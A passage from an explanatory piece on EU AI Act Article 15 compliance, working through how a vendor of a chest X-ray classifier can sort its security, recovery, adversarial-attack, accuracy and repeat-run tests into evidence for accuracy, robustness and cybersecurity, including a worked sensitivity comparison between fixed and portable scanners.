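| Recovery exercise | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Correct scores while the server is running normally |
| Attack test with doctored X-rays | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Performance on new scanners |
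| Clinical accuracy study | Accuracy, Article 15(1) and (3) | Performance on patients and scanners outside the study |
| Repeat-run test | None directly | Whether the repeated score is right |

In the penetration test, outside testers spent a week on the viewer and server and found a settings page that didn't require a login. The vendor fixed it. The test is good evidence of conventional security, but even a flawless result would show nothing about the model.

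For the recovery exercise, staff switched off the server, restored the classifier on another machine within three hours, and checked that 200 stored X-rays got the same scores as before. The exercise supports the robustness requirement, which mentions back-up plans, and the cybersecurity requirement, because the hospital would need the same procedure after a ransomware attack. The security department did the work, so a vendor that sorted its evidence by department would file the exercise only under cybersecurity.

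The vendor could mistakenly put the attack test in its robustness file, because engineers often call what the test measures "adversarial robustness". The vendor would then still have no evidence about accidental changes, and its cybersecurity file would lack a test of the model.

The accuracy study can serve two purposes if the vendor recorded which scanner took each image. Suppose it included 500 diseased X-rays. The classifier caught 380 of the 400 from fixed scanners and 88 of the 100 from portable ones. Overall sensitivity, the share of diseased X-rays it caught, was 93.6%, which is evidence of accuracy. The difference between the scanners is evidence about robustness:

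95% − 88% = 7 percentage points

With so few images from portable scanners, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 0 to 14 points. The vendor needs more of these images before it can claim that the classifier works equally well on both.

In the repeat-run test, the vendor scored 300 stored X-rays ten times each, and no score varied by more than 0.001. Article 15 requires consistent performance, not identical scores, so this result does not meet any of the three requirements by itself. It does make the other results more credible, because the vendor can rule out random variation between runs as the cause of a difference between scanners.

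None of the five tests used images from a scanner that was absent from the training data, so the vendor needs another robustness test. It also needs records of who could change the training labels, since neither the penetration test nor the attack test would reveal poisoned data.

Once the Official Journal cites the new standards, tests that follow them could give the vendor a presumption of conformity for accuracy, robustness and resistance to AI-specific attacks. The penetration test may still not give one, because the draft of prEN 18282 does not cover conventional security and the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices. Unless a certificate under Article 42(2) or a future joint standard for medical AI covers conventional security, such as the login page, the vendor will have to prove that part of its security without a presumption.
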